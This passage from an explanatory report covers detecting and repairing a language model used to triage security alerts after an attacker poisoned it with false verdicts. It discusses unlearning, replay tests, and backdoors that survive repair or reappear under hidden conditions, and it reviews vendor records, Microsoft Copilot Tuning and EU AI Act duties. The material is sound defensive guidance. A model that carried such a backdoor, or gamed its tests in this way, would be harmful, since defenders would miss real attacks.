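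Bouger and colleagues suggest planting a backdoor and then removing it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plant known backdoors in a compromised model to eliminate unknown ones. A security vendor should try this only on a copy that isn't handling real alerts, because if the removal failed the customer would have two blind spots.

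### Checking the repair

The natural way to check a repaired model is to compare it with one retrained without the unwanted data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining a large language model is too expensive, so researchers use indirect measures instead. Retraining a small adapter is cheap enough, but a vendor that has done so might as well use the retrained adapter instead of the unlearned one. The comparison makes more sense as a way to test an unlearning method on a small model before using it on a large one.

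A replay test on the target is necessary but easy to misread. Suppose the vendor replays 300 attacks on "svc-backup" and the repaired model closes none of the alerts, whereas a clean model like Canale's would close about 80. The repaired model probably now calls everything on that account malicious, so the account name still determines its answer. To check, the tester should run the same attacks under other account names and add alerts from genuine backups. After a good repair, the model's results for "svc-backup" are close to a clean model's on both attacks and genuine backups.

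The test should also cover names and details that were not part of the repair. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other patterns could still set off the backdoor in image classifiers more than 90% of the time after a defence had neutralised the original trigger. They searched for those patterns with access to the model's internals, which a thief with an analyst's password wouldn't have. But an attacker might use a variant such as "svc-backup2" or "SVC_BACKUP" by chance.

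An unlearned effect can also return if the vendor keeps training the same weights. If unlearning only weakened the connection between "svc-backup" and "benign", a few weeks of honest verdicts on the nightly backups could restore it. *Downgrade to Upgrade* reports that cruder methods of calculating the weight adjustments, which use less information about the loss, often make unlearning more durable.

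The vendor can test for this by training a copy of the repaired model on, say, 100 honest verdicts about backups and repeating the replay test. It needs to do the same with a clean model, because some tests teach a model what they are supposed to detect, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. If the share of attacks closed rises from 27% to 60% in the repaired model but only to 30% in the clean one, the old connection was probably still there. If it rises to 60% in both, the new verdicts caused the increase.

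Finally, whoever carries out the unlearning can cheat. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still return to its old behavior under a hidden condition. This requires control over the unlearning, so a stolen analyst account would not be enough. A customer that doesn't fully trust its vendor or the vendor's contractor can reduce the risk by choosing its own test alerts and keeping them secret until the test, though this won't find a condition the customer doesn't think to test.

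### Where unlearning is worth trying

Unlearning is a poor choice for the company in the invented case because its vendor has the training records, a clean earlier version, and an adapter that takes little compute to retrain. Other vendors may lack these advantages.

A vendor that has lost both the original data and every clean earlier version of the model can't roll back or retrain properly. The customer's case files may still contain the false verdicts and a few hundred honest ones. That is more than Zhao, Lin and Zhao used, so it is reasonable to try unlearning, as long as alerts on the target go to analysts until the tests are finished.

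Unlearning also brings real savings for a large model that many customers share, since retraining it might take weeks. But any loss of accuracy affects every customer. On a service with as many alerts as Sophos's, about 3.1 million in six months, a drop of three percentage points would mean about 93,000 more wrong answers. The vendor would do better to use unlearning until the next planned training run, then leave the false verdicts out of that run.

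Unlearning can also follow retraining. If an audit has found 96 of the 120 false verdicts and a replay test shows that the retrained model still favours "svc-backup", the vendor knows what the model should unlearn but not which other 24 verdicts are false. Further training on attack alerts with different account names could weaken the remaining effect while the company looks for those verdicts.

In an emergency, a simpler alternative to unlearning is to send every alert on the account to a person. This change takes minutes, can't damage the model and is easy to reverse.

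## What vendors disclose and what to ask for

The company in the invented case could repair its model because the vendor still had version 1, the base model and the training records. A customer holds few of these itself and may not find out what its vendor kept until after an attack.

Public documentation can give some warning. Microsoft documents tenant-specific training unusually well for Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which trains language models on a company's documents so that AI agents write, summarise and answer questions in the company's style. Copilot Tuning is an office product and does not sort security alerts, but a customer of a security product trained the same way would need the same records.

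| Task | Records it needs | What Microsoft documents for Copilot Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Find false verdicts | Each verdict with its analyst, date and comment | A copy of the training files, and metadata about it on request |
| Establish what a version learned from | The exact training set of every version | The same copy, for up to two years |
| Roll back | Earlier adapters, their base model and instructions | Nothing about restoring an earlier version |
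| Retrain in the same way | Training settings | General methods, which change over time |
| Check a repair | Closure rates for each account, before and after | Scores against goals that the customer sets |
| Reopen closed alerts | A log of which version gave each answer | Nothing about such a log |

### Copilot Tuning's snapshot

A user selects files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and the software trains on a snapshot of them. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the snapshot does not reflect later changes to the files, so the customer has to retrain to include them. In an older FAQ, Microsoft advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". If a company kept its verdicts in such a file, trained a model on 30 June and deleted the 60 false verdicts the next morning, the deletion would not affect the model.

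A fixed snapshot helps an investigator because it stays the same even if an attacker later edits the original file. Customers can ask Microsoft's support staff for metadata about the snapshot, but the guide does not specify what the metadata includes or describe a way to download the snapshot. If the metadata includes file names and dates, an investigator could tell which files the model learned from, but not which lines in them were false.

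Retention policies on the original files do not apply to the snapshot, so setting SharePoint to preserve a file for an investigation does not preserve the snapshot's copy. The two-year limit appears in the guide and in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an IT company's repost of a Microsoft notice. Neither covers what happens to an agent still in use after two years. It might keep running after the record of its training is gone.

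Deletion is the bigger danger because deleting a tuned agent also deletes its model and its snapshot. Microsoft suggests deleting an agent that has become "obsolete or problematic", which includes a poisoned one. Investigators who did so would lose the best record of what the model learned from, along with the model they need for replay tests.

Administrators can block the agent instead, which immediately stops people using it. Switching off tuning for the whole tenant is less reliable. This prevents the use of tuned agents according to one passage of the guide, but users can keep using them according to a table and a later passage. An administrator who switches off tuning in an emergency should check whether the agent still answers.

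### "No rollback occurs"

This phrase in Microsoft's guide means that existing agents stay as they are when an administrator restricts who may tune agents or turns tuning off. It is about access, although it can look like an admission that customers cannot return to an earlier version. The behavior is sensible because a change of permissions should not silently replace a model that people rely on.

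Microsoft's guide, overview, process description and older answers do not mention a way for customers to restore an earlier version of a model. According to the overview, people can keep using the existing agent while training runs, and evaluation results then determine whether the new model is ready to publish. Microsoft does not explain what happens to the old model after that.

A customer might work around this by creating a new agent for each round of training and leaving the old one in place. Microsoft allows several tuned models, and each agent should keep its own model and snapshot until someone deletes it. Microsoft does not describe this as a backup method, so a customer would have to test it before relying on it.

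Retraining has clearer support. If a person whose data went into a model makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Microsoft tells the customer to retrain the model. Retraining would also remove false records, provided the customer had found them. But Microsoft uses a different "recipe" for each kind of task and notes that the recipes change over time, so a customer who compared the old and retrained models could not be sure whether a difference came from the corrected data or from a new recipe. Foundry is better in this respect because it keeps a record of each training job.

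The evaluation before publication may not catch poisoning. For agents that answer questions, the software can generate test questions and answers from sample files that the customer supplies. If those files contain the same false statements, the test will count them as correct.

It is also unclear whether users' ratings affect the weights. Microsoft describes a reinforcement learning stage in which a model learns to repeat answers that got positive feedback and avoid those that somebody flagged. However, according to the administrator guide, the only training data is the SharePoint content the user selected, and according to the older answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go to Microsoft's product team. If ratings change the weights, an attacker could use them to poison the model, and a snapshot of SharePoint files might contain no trace of the attack.

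### The pause, and what comes after it

These are the terms of a preview for organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. Microsoft has since paused tuning. According to a later notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, customers had until 20 August 2026 to finish any training, and Microsoft would then discard incomplete runs. Microsoft planned to move tuning to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, with a preview from September and general release from December, but agents would not move automatically.

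Agents that already had tuned models would keep using them during the pause. A customer that discovered poisoned data in late August could therefore block or delete the agent but could not retrain it. In its notice, the vendor promised guidance on reusing old models in the new system but did not mention their snapshots. Anyone who still has a tuned agent should find out whether its snapshot will be available after the move.

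Microsoft has also announced a broader service. In *Frontier Tuning* (2026), Ranveer Chandra, who leads the work, describes a system that "improves continuously as it learns from each interaction" and produces models, "skills", instructions for coordinating agents and the software that runs them. Restoring an old model would not be enough if poisoned feedback had also changed one of the skills. Because the system learns continuously, there may also be no obvious version to restore unless it saves one at regular intervals. The announcement does not mention saved versions.

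*What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a process in which a developer compares a proposed version of an agent with the one in service and decides whether to release it. The optimising software never changes a working agent by itself. This process would help against a new fault, but less against one that is already in service. If version 3 of the triage model is in service and version 4 is trained on the same 120 false verdicts, both will dismiss the same attacks and the comparison will show no decline, so the developer also needs to compare version 4 with version 1.

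### What a promise about training data covers

Many customers ask vendors whether they train on customer data, and vendors usually answer about shared models. Radiant Security says its product works "without using customer data to train shared models". Microsoft similarly promises that models tuned with Copilot Tuning are private and that the customer's data does not train general models for other tenants.

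This promise matters for privacy because a company's alerts name its staff, machines and weaknesses, and it has good reason to keep them out of a model that other customers use. The promise also means that one customer's false verdicts cannot reach another through a shared model.

The vendor in the invented case could make and keep the same promise, because it used all 15,000 verdicts to train one adapter for one customer. The adapter still learned from the 120 false verdicts. The promise would not entitle the company to see the training set, run test alerts or get version 1 back. Strict privacy can even slow the investigation. Microsoft's staff, for example, need the customer's explicit approval to see the data in Copilot Tuning. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the customer should know in advance who can give that approval on a weekend.

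Trellix and Trend Micro say they do not train on customer data at all. If that is true, false verdicts cannot reach the weights through training, although they could still enter a memory. Splunk's documents conflict on whether it trains on customer data.

Even if a vendor promises that data never leaves the customer's systems, what a model learned from the data may still leave. In federated learning, which Radiant Security describes as one alternative to collecting everyone's data, the vendor sends the model to the customer and it trains there. Only the adjustments to its weights go back to the vendor, which merges them with adjustments from other customers. False verdicts could then influence a model that everyone uses, and the vendor would have no verdicts to search. Radiant does not say that it uses this method.

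Radiant also warns that vendors can change their models at any time, so the model a customer relies on may later behave differently. It promises "audit trails, and reversible actions" for its own product. These actions are probably things the agent does, such as blocking an account. Unblocking the account is useful, but it does not undo what a model has learned.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists a requirement for, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that poison the training data. That would cover most of the work in the invented case, from finding the false verdicts to repairing the model.

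A separate rule applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. A triage model fits that description well if the alerts it closes are added to its training set as benign verdicts. The attacker's original 120 verdicts are a weaker fit because a person entered them, but the rule on poisoned data covers those. A vendor that trains a new adapter each quarter might also argue that the feedback rule does not apply, because no single version continues to learn.

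Neither rule gives the customer a right to the training records or to an earlier version. The European Commission text mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" only as measures that may be used for robustness. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, but an overall figure would hardly reveal this kind of attack. The invented company has about 139 alerts a day, and "svc-backup" sets off one a night. If the model got every "svc-backup" alert wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.7 percentage points.

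Most triage models probably do not count as high-risk. AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital helps interpret the law and is not itself binding, but this one is fairly clear. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. A model that only sorts security alerts at a waterworks would fall outside the category.

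The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. Some security products also act on their verdicts, and one that wrongly disconnected a machine could stop a pump. Under the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component can qualify if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", even if safety is not its function. The legislators' reasons for the change, published in the EU's law database EUR-Lex, let the provider determine whether a product is meant to have a safety function. A vendor's description of its product may therefore affect the vendor's duties.

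Connected devices may be another exception. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a document in which the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to count as high-risk. The report is undated and may describe the position before the amendment. It also concerns radio equipment rules, which do not obviously apply to a cloud triage service.

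These duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which already have to meet EU safety rules. A company that discovers false verdicts before the duties apply has to rely on its contract.

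### Questions for the contract

A customer should ask these before it signs, when the vendor has the most reason to answer:

1. **Does our analysts' feedback change any model's weights, and do other customers use that model?** The answer determines whether deleting a false verdict is enough, and whether the vendor can repair the model for one customer alone.
2. **Can we export every verdict with its analyst, time, comment and later changes?** With this the company can search for false verdicts and audit the rest, even if the vendor is slow to help.
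3. **Will you list the verdicts in each version's training set, including any you added or left out?** The list shows which versions are safe for a rollback. After retraining, it also shows whether the false verdicts really stayed out.
4. **How long do you keep earlier versions with everything needed to run them, and how quickly can you restore one?** Rollback depends on this. The answer should cover the base model and the instructions as well as the adapter.
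5. **If we mark verdicts as false, will you retrain without them, or with corrected labels, and by when?** This makes retraining from audited data possible. The vendor should agree to use the same settings as before, or to tell the customer what has changed.
6. **Can we run our own test alerts and see the results for each account?** Replay tests need a copy of the model that neither triggers responses nor adds the test alerts to its training data. They can reveal a target and check any repair, including unlearning.
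7. **Do you log which version judged each alert?** The company needs this log to decide which closed alerts to reopen.
8. **Can we stop training and deletion the same day, including at your cloud provider?** A stop protects the evidence and keeps the false verdicts out of another version.

The fourth answer should be a number of days. Version 1 finished training at the end of March, so it was about 230 days old when the company discovered the attack on 15 November. A vendor that deleted old versions after 180 days would have had no clean version left. Keeping them for a year would have been enough in this case.

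Storage cost is a poor reason to keep fewer adapters. The GPT-3 adapter that Hu and colleagues described was 35 megabytes, so eight quarterly adapters of that size would take up 280 megabytes. A product that retrained after each of the company's 20,000 verdicts a year would produce 700 gigabytes of adapters annually, but saving one a week would take less than 2 gigabytes.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep old versions. If a model is like a copy of its training data, every old version is another copy that someone may ask the vendor to delete. An employee's valid request could require the company to give up version 1 just when it is needed. The contract can set a fixed period for keeping old versions, and the customer's lawyers should decide beforehand how to handle deletion requests during an investigation.

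Vendors may also refuse to reveal training settings, to protect their methods from competitors and to avoid helping attackers. The learning rate, for example, strongly affects how many false verdicts an attack needs. The customer doesn't need to know the rate if the vendor promises to record and reuse it. The customer can also do without a copy of the weights, since few customers could do much with them and the base model may belong to another company. A right to have version 1 restored is more useful than a right to download it.

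Test results for each account are also sensitive because they would show an attacker which accounts the model clears most readily. So the vendor can send them to a named security manager rather than show them on the analysts' ordinary screens, where someone with a stolen password could read them.

Vendors have less reason to withhold the list of verdicts in a training set, because the customer's own analysts made those verdicts and a list of reference numbers would reveal little about how the vendor trains. If a vendor cannot produce the list, it probably cannot show that a retrained model is free of the false verdicts either.
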